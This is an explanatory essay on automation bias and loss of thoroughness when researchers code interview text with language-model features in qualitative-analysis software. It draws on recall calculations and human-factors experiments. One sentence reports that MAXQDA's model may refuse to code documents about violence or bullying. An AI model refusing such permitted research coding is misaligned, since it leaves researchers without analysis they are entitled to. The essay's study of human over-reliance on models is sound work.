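# Automation bias and loss of thoroughness when people code text with an AI model

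## What does it mean to code a text with a model's help?

To code a text is to mark passages in it and give each one a short label. Researchers who work with interviews, open survey answers or field notes do this to find what recurs across hundreds of pages. Their software can now do part of the coding with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to sort and generate language. A researcher might, for example, interview thirty people about why they missed a hospital appointment and code the first twenty transcripts line by line. She knows that a model has already coded all thirty, or will code them tonight, and by transcript twenty-five she is skimming. She looks for the familiar words (bus, parking, work) and trusts the model to pick up anything odd. Neither she nor the model marks the half-sentence in transcript twenty-eight where a man says he stayed away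 because a receptionist had laughed at his name.

Her finished file looks the same as one from a careful reader who read every line and found nothing there. It is also unclear why she skimmed. She expected the model's help, but reading thirty transcripts may also have tired her.

### Codes and codebooks

The label is called a code, and the person who applies it is the coder. A codebook lists the codes with their definitions. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that each definition needs criteria for what the code includes and excludes. In the appointment study, "transport" might cover any difficulty in reaching the hospital but not parking fees, which go under "cost".

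Coders get their codes in two ways, as Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, set out. In deductive coding the researcher fixes the categories beforehand and applies them to the text. In inductive coding the codes arise from the text as she reads. Many projects are hybrids. Here is an invented passage from one of the interviews:

"I had the letter on the fridge. But the bus only goes twice a day now, and last time I sat there three hours and nobody told me why. So I thought, well, they won't miss me."

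Suppose the deductive codebook has four codes: transport, cost, forgetting and waiting time.

| Words in the transcript | Deductive code | Inductive code |
|---|---|---|
| "I had the letter on the fridge" | none (she had not forgotten) | knew and stayed away |
| "the bus only goes twice a day now" | transport | bus service cut |
| "last time I sat there three hours" | waiting time | long wait last time |
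| "nobody told me why" | none | left without explanation |
| "they won't miss me" | none | feels she does not matter |

If a deductive coder passes over the bus, anyone with the codebook can point to the mistake. But an inductive coder who passes over "they won't miss me" has broken no rule, because that code wasn't on any list until somebody thought of it.

In practice, researchers mix the two. Kirsten and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers in human-computer interaction, most of whom worked inductively. They typically built a first codebook from part of the data, often around a tenth, revised it on further small batches, and then applied it to everything else. They counted that last stage among the most time-consuming, and one said that when a new code turns up late, somebody has to go back through all the text already coded. A model could therefore save many hours at this stage, but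 this is also when researchers least welcome a new idea, with or without a model.

### Four ways to share the work

Three long-established packages for qualitative data analysis (QDA), ATLAS.ti, MAXQDA and NVivo, added language models between March 2023 and September 2024, according to the University of Surrey's *AI Tools for QDA*. The packages differ in detail, but how carefully a person codes depends on whether the person or the model reads the text first, and on what the other is then shown.

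**The model codes first and the person reviews.** Pre-annotation means that a machine labels the text before the person starts. When the person then reviews, corrects or completes those labels, the arrangement is one kind of human in the loop. In ATLAS.ti's AI Coding, the program marks and labels passages, and the user edits, merges or removes the results. In MAXQDA, the user first writes a definition of a single code. MAXQDA's *AI Coding* explains that the program then marks the segments that seem to fit, attaches a reason to each, and takes the user to the first one. A user who goes from one marked segment to the next can skip the text in between.

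A coder, especially one who has not read the software's manual, may wrongly assume that unmarked text holds nothing relevant. Some of the gaps are by design. The tool described in ATLAS.ti's *Intentional AI Coding*, which codes in answer to the user's research questions, works paragraph by paragraph and skips very short paragraphs. It also drops any paragraph that occurs more than once, since such repeats are usually interview questions or speakers' names. It could therefore skip an answer like "I was scared" if it stands alone on its line, and if two patients both replied "Nobody told me", it could drop both replies. With MAXQDA, the model may refuse to code documents about violence or bullying, and a second run on the same text sometimes finds segments that the first did not.

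Checking a sample of the model's labels cannot reveal passages the model failed to label if the sample contains only labelled text. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one of the researchers audited 60 random passages per code, all drawn from those the model had marked as fitting. The audit was meant to find wrongly applied labels, and it is a sound way to do that.

Liu and colleagues used models to help build a codebook of 67 items from teachers' conversations with an AI platform. Researchers checked samples of the output and decided what entered the codebook. Three people then applied it to 2,560 new messages and found that they needed five more codes, among them "Classroom Management" and "School District Finance". Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that human coding found gaps that processing more text had missed. That seems right, though the new messages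 also came from a later period, and teachers may have begun to ask for different things.

**A person codes first, and the model applies the codes to more text.** *Structuring Human-AI Productive Interdependence by Strategic Level of Automation Selection* (Zhou, Meijer-Irons and Murillo, 2026) describes how a team at Google analysed an internal survey that drew about 10,000 comments each time it ran. A researcher wrote the codebook and coded 100 comments as examples. The model coded the next 900, and the team checked all of them by hand. The model then coded at scale, working from the checked set.

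The codebook and the examples may not cover everything in the remaining text. If the researcher's examples are all about buses and parking, the model has no basis for recognizing that a passage about a laughing receptionist belongs in the study. The researcher also can't count on a warning. Zhou and colleagues report that the system did not flag the problem when the model had difficulty with an ambiguous code, and they would like future systems to flag such problems.

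A companion page of MAXQDA's *AI Coding* suggests letting the model check existing coding for inconsistencies or missing codes. This is a sensible use, but a coder who knows the check is coming may leave the hard passages for the model, which is then no longer checking a full reading.

**The person and the model code separately, and then their codes are compared.** Blind coding is coding done without having seen the model's labels. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) describes a small comparison of this kind, in which the same six interviews from two health-care sites were coded for four codes, both manually and with a model's help. Some systems keep the two less separate. *DeTAILS* (2025) describes one called CollabCoder, in which analysts code independently but may accept a model's suggestions before they reconcile their codes with one another.

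The coder can mistake agreement with the model for evidence that nothing was missed. If two readers both overlook a sentence, they agree about it, so it won't come up when they discuss their differences. Intercoder agreement, the usual measure of how far two coders give the same labels, has this limit among others. The coder may also assume that the model reads the text the same way she does. In the health-care comparison, the human coding focused on how people dealt with each other, while the model's focused on structures and processes. The researchers also noticed that the model's answers leaned toward positive accounts and underreported barriers. That matters for interviews about missed appointments, which are mostly about barriers.

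**The model offers suggestions passage by passage.** In the web version of ATLAS.ti, the user highlights a passage, asks for suggested codes and adds the ones she wants with a plus button. MAXQDA's *AI New Code Suggestions* similarly lists possible new codes for the selected text. NVivo proposes narrower codes, on request, for passages already under a broad code, according to the University of Surrey's *NVivo 15 distinguishing features* (2026). Each proposed code is ticked by default, and the user accepts any she does not untick, as Lumivero's *AI Assistant* help page explains.

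In this arrangement the coder chooses the passages, so the model contributes nothing on text the coder passes over. This is easy to forget after an afternoon with the suggestion box open. A narrower mistake is to treat the model's list of suggestions as complete. If the model proposes "transport" and "waiting time" for the woman with the letter on her fridge, both labels fit, but it may not occur to anyone to add "feels she does not matter".

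### Bias, complacency and recall

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgment. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the usual formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, who call it the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They derive two kinds of mistake from this definition. A commission error is accepting a wrong suggestion, as when the model labels "I had the letter on the fridge" as forgetting and the coder lets the label stand. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not point to it, as when the model leaves "they won't miss me" uncoded and the coder reads on.

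Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate warrants. If one in five of the model's labels is wrong and the coder checks only one in fifty, she is complacent, even if the labels she skipped happen to be right. Over-reliance, the loosest of these terms, means following or trusting a machine where it is wrong or incomplete. A coder over-relies on the model if she sees it do well on "transport" and therefore lets it handle "shame" without checking its work. Kirsten and colleagues warn that qualitative researchers may accept plausible suggestions without questioning them. Participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) had a similar worry, which one comment described as "agree with the code without being analytical".

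Researchers define complacency and automation bias differently. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both, and counts both omission and commission errors as results of automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues' *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* instead ties automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. A figure for "automation bias" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors it includes.

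Recall is the share of all relevant passages that a coder, a model, or both together find. Thoroughness is the share that the coder finds by reading the text herself. One can rise while the other falls, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a set of transcripts contains 20 passages that belong under "transport". A coder working alone finds 16 of them, so her thoroughness is 80%. The model finds 14, a recall of 70%. If she still reads as carefully when she uses the model, and her misses are unrelated to the model's, about 11 passages will be on both lists. Together they find 16 + 14 − 11 = 19, or 95%. If she skims instead, she might find only 10, with 7 on both lists. Together they then find 10 + 14 − 7 = 17, or 85%. Her thoroughness has dropped from 80% to 50%, but the finished coding still includes more of the relevant passages than she would have found alone.

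That result depends on her and the model missing different things. If they tend to miss the same passages, such as the odd half-sentences, then 9 of her 10 might already be on the model's list. The joint total would then be 15, or 75%, which is worse than her working alone. The calculation also assumes that someone knows there were 20 passages to find, which nobody does in inductive coding.

### Three separate claims

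The worry about the researcher with thirty interviews contains three claims that are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

One risk is that people accept wrong labels from the model. Testing this requires labels known to be wrong, and a comparison with the labels that coders give the same passages when they see no suggestion. Without the comparison, a study would count misreadings that coders would have made anyway as errors caused by the model.

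Another error is failing to add what the model left out. Wrong labels can't be used to test for this, because the error happens where there is no label. The test requires a set of relevant passages that the model did not mark and, again, some coders who worked without the model. A coder could reject every bad suggestion and still add nothing, and she would look excellent by the usual standard of reviewing.

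The remaining claim is that people read less as the work goes on because they expect the model's help. Testing this would require measuring thoroughness early and late in the job, rather than giving the whole job a single score. Coders who expect help would have to be compared with coders who do not, because coders get tired even without a model. The early and late texts would also have to be equally rich, because later interviews often repeat earlier ones. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on clinical decision support, describes people as least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. Only the first of these conditions concerns what people expect from the machine, so the effect of expectation is easily confused with other causes.

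Whether a coder can safely skip pages that a model has already coded depends on what the model tends to miss, and she will not learn that from the passages it marked. Her expectation that she can skip them is still understandable. San José State University's *Using AI to Assist Qualitative Data Analysis* (2026) advises researchers to think of AI as a research assistant, and few people reread every page that a good assistant has been through.

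## Why would expecting the model's help lower a coder's effort?

The researcher with thirty interviews might skim transcript twenty-five because other work needs her attention, because her own reading no longer seems to matter, because she has watched the model get one label after another right, or because she has roughly worked out that careful reading isn't worth the time. These explanations come mostly from research on pilots, plant operators and people working in groups, and only a little of it concerns people who code text. All four could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about when she will skim and what would make her stop skimming.

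### Other work takes her attention

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when a person's manual tasks compete with an automated task for attention. Someone who steers an aircraft by hand while a machine monitors the engines will look at the engine gauges less often.

Once the model has coded the transcripts, they become the coder's automated task, while revising the codebook, preparing the next interview and answering her email remain manual. On this explanation, she needn't have a high opinion of the model to give the transcripts less attention, because text that already has labels can wait. She could look at every line of transcript twenty-eight and still miss the receptionist because she is thinking about the codebook, so the time she spends on a page is a poor guide to how well she reads it.

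Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. Experienced qualitative researchers may therefore not be immune, though the experts in this research were experts at other work, such as flying. Competing work should do less harm in coding than in flying, because a coder can finish her email and go back to the transcript, while a pilot who is busy when a gauge moves may never get a second look. If competing work were the only cause of lower effort, a coder with nothing else to do would read as carefully with the model as without it.

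Researchers established when complacency occurs before they explained why. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the earlier findings as lacking strong psychological theory and offers a computer simulation of a human operator. The simulation is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. It reproduced the basic decline in monitoring, the effect of variation in the machine's reliability, and the effect of handing control back to the person from time to time. The network has nothing like an opinion about whether its work is needed, so people may reduce their effort with less reasoning than the remaining explanations assume. This is only suggestive, because a quite different mechanism could reproduce the same findings.

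### Her own reading seems dispensable

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. In *Social Loafing*, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams (1993) pooled 78 studies and found the effect across many kinds of tasks and groups of people. Their explanation is that people work hard on a shared task if they think their own work will affect a result they care about. How much people loafed depended strongly on whether anyone could evaluate their individual contribution, how meaningful the task was, and how well they expected their co-workers to perform.

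Coding with a model seems to encourage coders to loaf. The model covers the same text, the coder expects it to do well, and the finished file may not show who found which passage. Her work is most needed for passages the model would never mark, like the one about the receptionist, but she can't know beforehand where they are.

It is less clear that people loaf when they work with a machine as they do when they work with other people. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) review research on why people rely on machines, and the evidence is mixed. People often respond to technology socially, which suggests that they might loaf with a machine too. But the review also describes an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurization plant. They could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator (in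 fact the same controller). Their willingness to hand it to the supposed person depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, but their willingness to hand it to the machine did not.

One possible reason is that operators felt they shared responsibility with a human partner but kept all of it with a machine. If coders feel the same way, they should loaf less beside a model than beside a colleague. However, the experiment measured delegation, and the explanation about responsibility is an interpretation of the result. Researchers tested for loafing more directly by having people inspect circuit boards that a robot had already checked.

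### Trust builds with each correct label

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose if it fails. Reliance is the behavior that may follow from that attitude. People tend to trust a machine more after it has repeatedly done what they wanted. By transcript twenty-five, the researcher may have checked two hundred of the model's labels and found nearly all of them right.

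A coder who has checked the model's labels and found them accurate has good reason to trust them. But because she checked only the text the model marked, she has learned almost nothing about what it left unmarked. If she concludes that the model also finds what matters, she is trusting it to do something she hasn't checked.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do, and overtrust as trust that exceeds what it can do. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's different functions. A coder whose trust is specific in this sense would rely on the model for "transport" and read the text for "shame" herself. Lee and See also describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course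 for 24 hours before it ran aground.

If trust builds this way, the most dangerous error is the first one after a long run of good work. Wickens and colleagues placed the machine's errors at that point in their experiment. But trust doesn't have to start low. Lee and See note that people often have no record of a machine's performance but do have a clear statement of its purpose, and may at first trust it on that basis. A coder who opens a feature called "AI Coding" could begin with high trust and lose some of it at the first obviously wrong label.

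The trust people report is also a poor guide to how they behave. Lee and See discuss a study by Singh and colleagues in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of a machine's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. One would expect the opposite. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but say this needs more investigation. Asking coders whether they trust the model is therefore unlikely to identify the ones who skim.

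### Careful reading costs more than it seems to return

The remaining explanation treats skimming as a choice, which makes it possible to write it down as a rule. Suppose a passage has a chance p of being relevant, finding a relevant passage is worth v, and reading a passage carefully costs c, measured in the same units as v. A coder working alone gains pv on average from each passage she reads, so careful reading pays if

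pv > c.

Now add a model with recall m. It will find a share m of the relevant passages whatever she does, so her reading adds something only for the remaining share, 1 − m. Careful reading then pays if

p(1 − m)v > c.

She doesn't know m, so she has to use the value she believes.

Take p = 0.2, v = 1 and c = 0.1. Without the model, the expected return from reading is 0.2, twice c, so she should read. If she believes that the model's recall is 0.7, the expected return drops to 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.06, which is less than c, so she skips. But if the model's recall is really 0.4, the return is 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.12, and skipping was a mistake. Rearranging the rule shows that reading is worthwhile whenever m is below 1 − c/(pv), which is 0.5 with these values.

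A coder might have 500 passages, 100 of them relevant, and find that reading all 500 carefully is worth the effort only if she finds more than 50 relevant ones. If she thinks the model has left 30 for her to find, careful reading won't seem worthwhile, even though it would be if the model has actually left 60.

The rule makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Careful reading finds every relevant passage, and skimming finds none. This matters a good deal. If careful reading finds only 80%, the return at a true recall of 0.4 is 0.096, and skipping is narrowly right after all.
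- She decides without seeing which passages the model has marked. If she can see the marks, and they are all correct, she can restrict herself to the unmarked text. About 7% of that text is relevant when the model's recall is 0.7 and about 13% when it is 0.4, so her decisions come out the same.
- Wrong labels cost nothing, and reading has no side benefits, such as a better understanding of the interviews.
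- Every passage is equally likely to be relevant, equally valuable, and equally likely to be caught by the model. Coding violates this one badly.

Few coders actually do this calculation. Lee and See discuss an approach that derives trust from this sort of expected-value calculation. They find it useful for judging how much trust would be appropriate, but think it probably overstates people's capacity to calculate and understates the role of feeling. The rule is likewise better as a standard for how much to read than as a description of how coders decide. It could still predict behavior if coders respond to effort and benefit without calculating. For instance, it implies that a better model should make people read less. An experiment with recruiters tested this by giving them algorithms of different quality.

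Beliefs about m can also come from hearsay. Lee and See cite work by Bliss and colleagues, who found that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but that gossip understating how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. A colleague's remark that the model "gets practically everything" might change a coder's estimate of m as much as a week of using the model would.

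The effort c can also change. An explanation attached to a marked passage may make that label easier to check, but reading an unmarked passage takes as much effort as before.

### What the coder and the model find together

As with the 20 transport passages, the finished coding may still improve when the coder reads less. Let h be her recall on the passages that the model missed. Together they find

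joint recall = m + (1 − m)h.

Suppose again that there are 100 relevant passages. The model finds 70 of them, and the coder would find 80 on her own.

| Her recall on what the model missed (h) | Passages she adds | Joint recall | Passages nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | 0.94 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.85 | 15 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.76 | 24 |

The pair does better than the coder alone as long as h is above one third. In general, the break-even value of h is (a − m)/(1 − m), where a is her recall when she works alone. The better the model, the less thorough she can be before the pair finds less than she would have found alone. With a model that finds 80 of the 100, she could stop reading and still match her unaided result.

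That total can be higher than what she would find alone even though she finds fewer of the passages the model misses. In the row with h = 0.5, the pair finds 85 passages, and she alone would have found 80. If the passages the model misses are no harder for her than the others, her 80 would have included 56 that the model also finds and 24 that it misses. When she works with the model and skims, she keeps all 70 of the model's passages but adds only 15 of her own. The study gains 14 passages that she would have overlooked and loses 9 that only she would have caught.

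The 14 passages gained are probably more mentions of buses and parking fees, and the passage about the man whom the receptionist laughed at is more likely to be among the 9 lost. A team that looks only at the total will see five more passages and reasonably conclude that the arrangement works.

A low h also doesn't prove that a coder put in less effort. The odd half-sentences that a model misses may be hard for people too, so a coder could have h = 0.2 while reading as carefully as usual.

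### Is skimming always a mistake?

A coder can reduce her effort without being biased. If the model's recall really is 0.7, the coder who skips the 500 passages leaves 30 relevant ones unfound and saves 50 units of effort. Under the rule, she chose correctly given those values, and she was not complacent, because more checking was not worth the effort. Her file will still contain 30 omission errors, and someone who only counted omissions could not tell her apart from a coder who skipped with far less reason.

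Alberdi et al. (2009) make a related argument about computer aids in general. When people do worse with an aid, they write, the cause may be the complicated ways people make decisions under uncertainty, although complacency often seems the natural explanation. How a person uses the computer's help depends on the details of the case, the person's skills and the design of the tool. The resulting decisions can still be bad, but the fact that someone missed something is not enough to show that complacency was the cause.

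A coder can also trust the model too little. If she believes that the model's recall is 0.3 when it is 0.7, she will spend 50 units of effort to find passages worth only 30. Lee and See count such distrust, like overtrust, as poor calibration. Coders who reread everything because they distrust the model gain little from using it.

So lower effort can be a sound choice when the coder's belief about the model is right, but coders have little good evidence for that belief. Checking the model's labels shows them how often those labels are correct, not how many relevant passages the model missed. To find the misses, they would have to read the unmarked text, which they have stopped doing. Even reading a whole transcript carefully may not help much. Among 40 unmarked passages, a coder would expect about three relevant ones if the model's recall is 0.7 and about five if it is 0.4. Those counts are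 so close that she could easily come away with the wrong belief.

Even a coder who is right about the model's overall recall may skip reading that she should have done. Suppose that 80 of the 100 relevant passages are routine and 20 are odd, and that the model finds 65 of the routine ones and 5 of the odd ones. Its recall is 0.7, as she believes. Suppose also that reading the text herself is worth the effort only if it yields the equivalent of more than 50 routine passages. She skips it because the model missed only 30 passages. But 15 of those 30 are odd, and if an odd passage is worth three routine ones to the study, the 30 are together worth 60 routine passages, so she should have read the text. A ratio of three to one seems modest in inductive coding, since the twentieth complaint about buses adds little and one remark about a receptionist may add a code.

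The rule's result also depends on whose effort and values go into it. The coder does the reading, while the value of a find goes mostly to the study and to whoever acts on it. A research assistant on a fixed fee might put v at 0.4 where the lead researcher would put it at 1. The assistant's return from careful reading is then 0.08 when she works alone, so she would skim even without a model. If the published paper states that the team read every transcript closely, skimming makes that statement false, even if the calculation favored skimming.

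### What the explanations predict

The explanations differ most clearly over timing and over what would restore careful reading.

| Explanation | When careful reading should decline | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Other work takes her attention | Whenever other tasks press, early or late | Fewer tasks at once |
| Her own reading seems dispensable | As soon as she learns that the model will code the same text | A separate record of what she finds |
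| Trust builds with correct labels | Gradually, as she checks labels and finds them right | Seeing a relevant passage that the model missed |
| Reading costs more than it returns | When she thinks the model's recall has risen, or when further finds lose value | A lower estimate of its recall, cheaper reading or more valuable finds |

A coder who has never seen the model's output has no correct labels on which to base trust. If she still becomes less thorough when she knows the model will run tonight, loafing or a guess about the model's recall explains the drop better than the model's past performance does, though she might trust the model because of its makers' claims.

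A coder's effort near the end of a project is harder to interpret, because v tends to fall as the work goes on. Qualitative researchers use the word "saturation" for the point at which further text yields few or no new codes. Near that point, a coder gains less from careful reading whether or not she has a model. In the example with p = 0.2 and c = 0.1, a coder working alone should read carefully until v falls below 0.5. If she works with a model and estimates its recall at 0.4, she should stop reading carefully once v falls below about 0.83. Between those two values, a coder with the model skims while a coder without it still reads carefully. Below 0.5, both skim.

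A study that compared the two coders only on the last transcripts could therefore find no effect of the model, even if the model had made one of them stop reading closely ten transcripts sooner. Circuit board inspection does not raise this difficulty in the same way, because a defect on the last board matters as much as one on the first.

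## Do coders slacken toward the end because of the model?

Nobody appears to have measured whether using a model makes people slacken toward the end of a text coding task. Studies of coding with a model have mostly examined outcomes such as agreement, workload and the codes people choose. The available evidence consists of researchers' remarks about how they worked, a fairly similar experiment with circuit boards, and research on people who monitor machines or check each other's work.

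### What researchers say about their own coding

Published accounts from 2024 to 2026 do not seem to include a coder who admits to skimming the later texts because a model would cover them. A few accounts include related worries. In *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2024), an interview study of 20 researchers, one participant asked, "How do I know I haven't missed something that is potentially interesting?" and another worried that some information might never get analysed. Both were concerned about gaps in the analysis, and neither said that they read less.

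In *A qualitative programme evaluation of New Era*, a study of a mentorship programme for women leaders in sport, two researchers read every transcript. One then coded half of them (12) by hand, and the other coded the full set with ChatGPT. The paper states this division of labour openly, which is different from a coder intending to read everything closely and then ceasing to do so.

Barnard, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating with AI as a Team Member in Qualitative Research Analysis*, describe client projects at the design agency Stby in which a language model drew up emerging findings while the interviews were still going on. When several people had done the interviewing, the model became the team member who "knows" the full dataset. That gives each researcher a reason to read colleagues' interviews less closely. Barnard and colleagues do not report that anyone did, but they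 warn that researchers can only verify a model's themes if they know the material themselves.

Reports of reduced effort are hard to interpret. The 18 qualitative researchers who tried the DeTAILS system for Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace reported a lower workload, which could mean less typing, less reading or less worry. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a preregistered study with 1,237 participants, found that people doing simple mental tasks felt they put in less effort with AI but took just as long. A coder who says the work felt easier may therefore have spent the usual time on it.

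The lack of reports of slackening is weak evidence that coders stay thorough. Coders who skim may not notice, and they have little reason to mention it in a methods section. Wheeler (2026), in *Technological reflexivity in practice*, cites a review that found researchers rarely document how they use analysis software. Some coders take precautions even without a model. The only coder in *A Mobile App Designed to Promote Shared Decision-Making*, a study with 14 interviews, deliberately tried to give every part of every transcript the same attention.

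A coder who leaves the late material to a model also relies on the model to code it well. In *Harnessing ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*, ChatGPT-3.5 coded an interview about living with diabetes in less detail as the transcript went on, and gave a single code to an answer that covered several topics. GPT-4 did noticeably better. Both models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but a coder could check for the same weakness by comparing the model's coding of the first and last pages.

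### Circuit boards, alone or after a robot

The closest experiment used pictures instead of text. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to find defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had apparently checked the same boards. They recruited 44 students and analysed results from 42, aged 22 to 30.

Each student viewed the same 320 images in a session of about 90 minutes, split into four blocks of 80. Every block contained 24 defects: cracked capacitors, surface scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and students moved the mouse over them to sharpen one small square at a time. This let the program record how much of each board they uncovered and how long that took.

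The researchers told each student about a robotic arm called Panda. They told the solo group that Panda would inspect a different set of boards, and the team group that they would double-check Panda's results, finding any defects it had missed and removing any wrong marks. Both groups then watched Panda photograph some boards. During the task, the team group saw red marks around the defects that Panda had supposedly found. Panda actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had placed the marks. They marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the last, which left five for the student to find unaided.

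| Measure | Alone | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Early defects found without a mark | about 80% over the whole session | no figure, because every early defect had a mark |
| The five late defects that had no mark in the team group | 4.23 found | 3.30 found |
| Share of each board uncovered | about 90%, falling slightly | about the same |
| Time per block | from about 25 minutes down to 15 | about the same |
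| Self-rated effort | high | high |

Students who worked after the robot missed an average of 1.7 of the five defects, while those who worked alone missed 0.8. Yet the two groups uncovered about as much of each board and spent about as long on it. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked after the robot kept moving the mouse as usual but took in less of what it revealed. A coder could likewise look at every line of transcript twenty-eight at her normal speed and not register the remark about the receptionist, and a log of her reading time would show nothing unusual.

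The students' ratings didn't reveal the difference either. Both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search, and both were neutral on whether their effort had dropped a little over time. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, which Cymek and colleagues summarize, had the opposite result. People who packed gift bags with a robot tended to report less effort than those who packed alone or with another person, but they filled as many bags. Self-rated effort can evidently differ when performance doesn't, and vice versa.

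The experiment shows a difference between the groups late in the job, but it can't show that the difference grew. Because the robot marked every early defect, nobody knows how many the team group would have found without marks in the first block. Three blocks of perfect marks may have made these students less suspicious, as Cymek and colleagues think possible. But the students may also have searched less attentively from the first board because they knew the robot had already checked it. The solo group shows no sign of slackening, since its members found about 80% of defects overall and 85% of the five late ones.

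The result is also statistically fragile. The reported p-value is 0.029, but the test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to about 0.07 in a two-sided test, so the researchers seem to have used a one-sided test. That is defensible because they predicted the direction in advance, but the result rests on only five defects per person. Students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one about human-robot collaboration and one about visual inspection, so the groups may have differed before the experiment began.

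Several features of the experiment make it a poor guide to text:

- Students knew the three kinds of defect beforehand. An inductive coder has no printed example of "feels she does not matter" to hold beside the transcript.
- The students saw the robot's marks, which may have drawn their eyes away from the rest of the board. A coder who expects the model to run tonight sees no marks at all.
- Ninety minutes of looking at images is much shorter than several weeks of interviews, and the students may have behaved well because they were in a laboratory.
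- Panda was a physical machine that the students could watch and hear. Cymek and colleagues chose a robot partly because people tend to treat robots as social partners, and software might have less effect.

### Does the machine itself cause the decline?

An older experiment includes the comparison of early and late performance that the circuit-board study lacks. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

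For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the varying one. Both groups had worked for the same time on the same tasks, so tiredness alone cannot explain the difference. A machine's behaviour can therefore affect how well people keep checking it over time.

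For coding, this suggests that a model with a steady error rate might encourage more slackening than one that is visibly good on some transcripts and bad on others. But the decline depended on participants having other work to do. When they only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. A coder reading transcripts in a quiet room is closer to that situation. The experiment also compared two patterns of machine reliability, whereas the question here is whether coders would read differently if they expected no model.

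Experiments on people who check each other's work come closer to that comparison. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner would inspect the same images after them or had already done so, but saw none of the partner's marks. Their position closely resembles that of a coder who knows that a model has coded the same transcripts, or will code them later, but hasn't seen the model's labels.

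Cymek expected both partnered groups to slack off but found that neither did. Each block of 80 images contained nine targets. On average, people working alone found 3.58 of them, first inspectors 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. All three groups sped up at about the same rate, from 8.8 seconds per image in the first block to 6.9 in the last. Detection didn't fall over the four blocks in any group.

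This is the best available evidence against the idea that merely knowing about a second reader makes people slacken. It isn't strong evidence about models, because the partners were strangers of unknown ability, while a coder may believe that the model finds nearly everything. Each group also had only about 20 people, enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one.

In a second experiment, Cymek showed second inspectors marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks covered every target in the first three blocks and none in the last. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, although only the difference from first inspectors was statistically reliable. They were quick from the start and kept a fairly constant pace, while the other two groups sped up. In the last block, second inspectors found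 about as many of the nine unmarked targets as people working alone (3.05 and 3.21). If seeing a partner's marks reduced their effort, it did so early, with no sign of a further decline toward the end.

Effort has fallen over time in at least one such study. Cymek and colleagues describe earlier work by Cymek and Manzey in which people checked the quality of chemicals after a partner who made almost no errors, while also doing two other tasks. The second checkers saw how good the partner's results were, checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who checked alone. The loafing did not appear when the partner's results stayed hidden. These studies suggest that a late decline is most likely when people can see good results from a partner and have other work to do, as a coder does when she switches between the model's labels and her email.

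Cymek also mentions an experiment in which people checked a document for errors. They spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the earlier reviewer was less reliable. This task at least involves text, but it differs from coding because the errors are already in the document, while a coder may have to think of the codes.

### Other reasons why late coding gets thinner

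Even if coders mark less in the last transcripts, the model may have nothing to do with it.

**Vigilance decrement** is the fall in detection during long periods of monitoring. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 by having people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Researchers have since observed the same decline in people who monitor industrial processes, supervise semi-automated trains or watch computer networks for intrusions. Coding is less monotonous than watching a dial, and a coder who loses concentration can reread the page, whereas Mackworth's observers had one chance at each jump. The decrement probably matters most when people code long runs of similar, short answers.

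**Fatigue** is broader than loss of vigilance. A coder who has spent six hours on difficult interviews may read badly in the seventh, however varied the material is. Rest should help with both problems, but a ten-minute break may restore vigilance and still do little for someone who needs a night's sleep.

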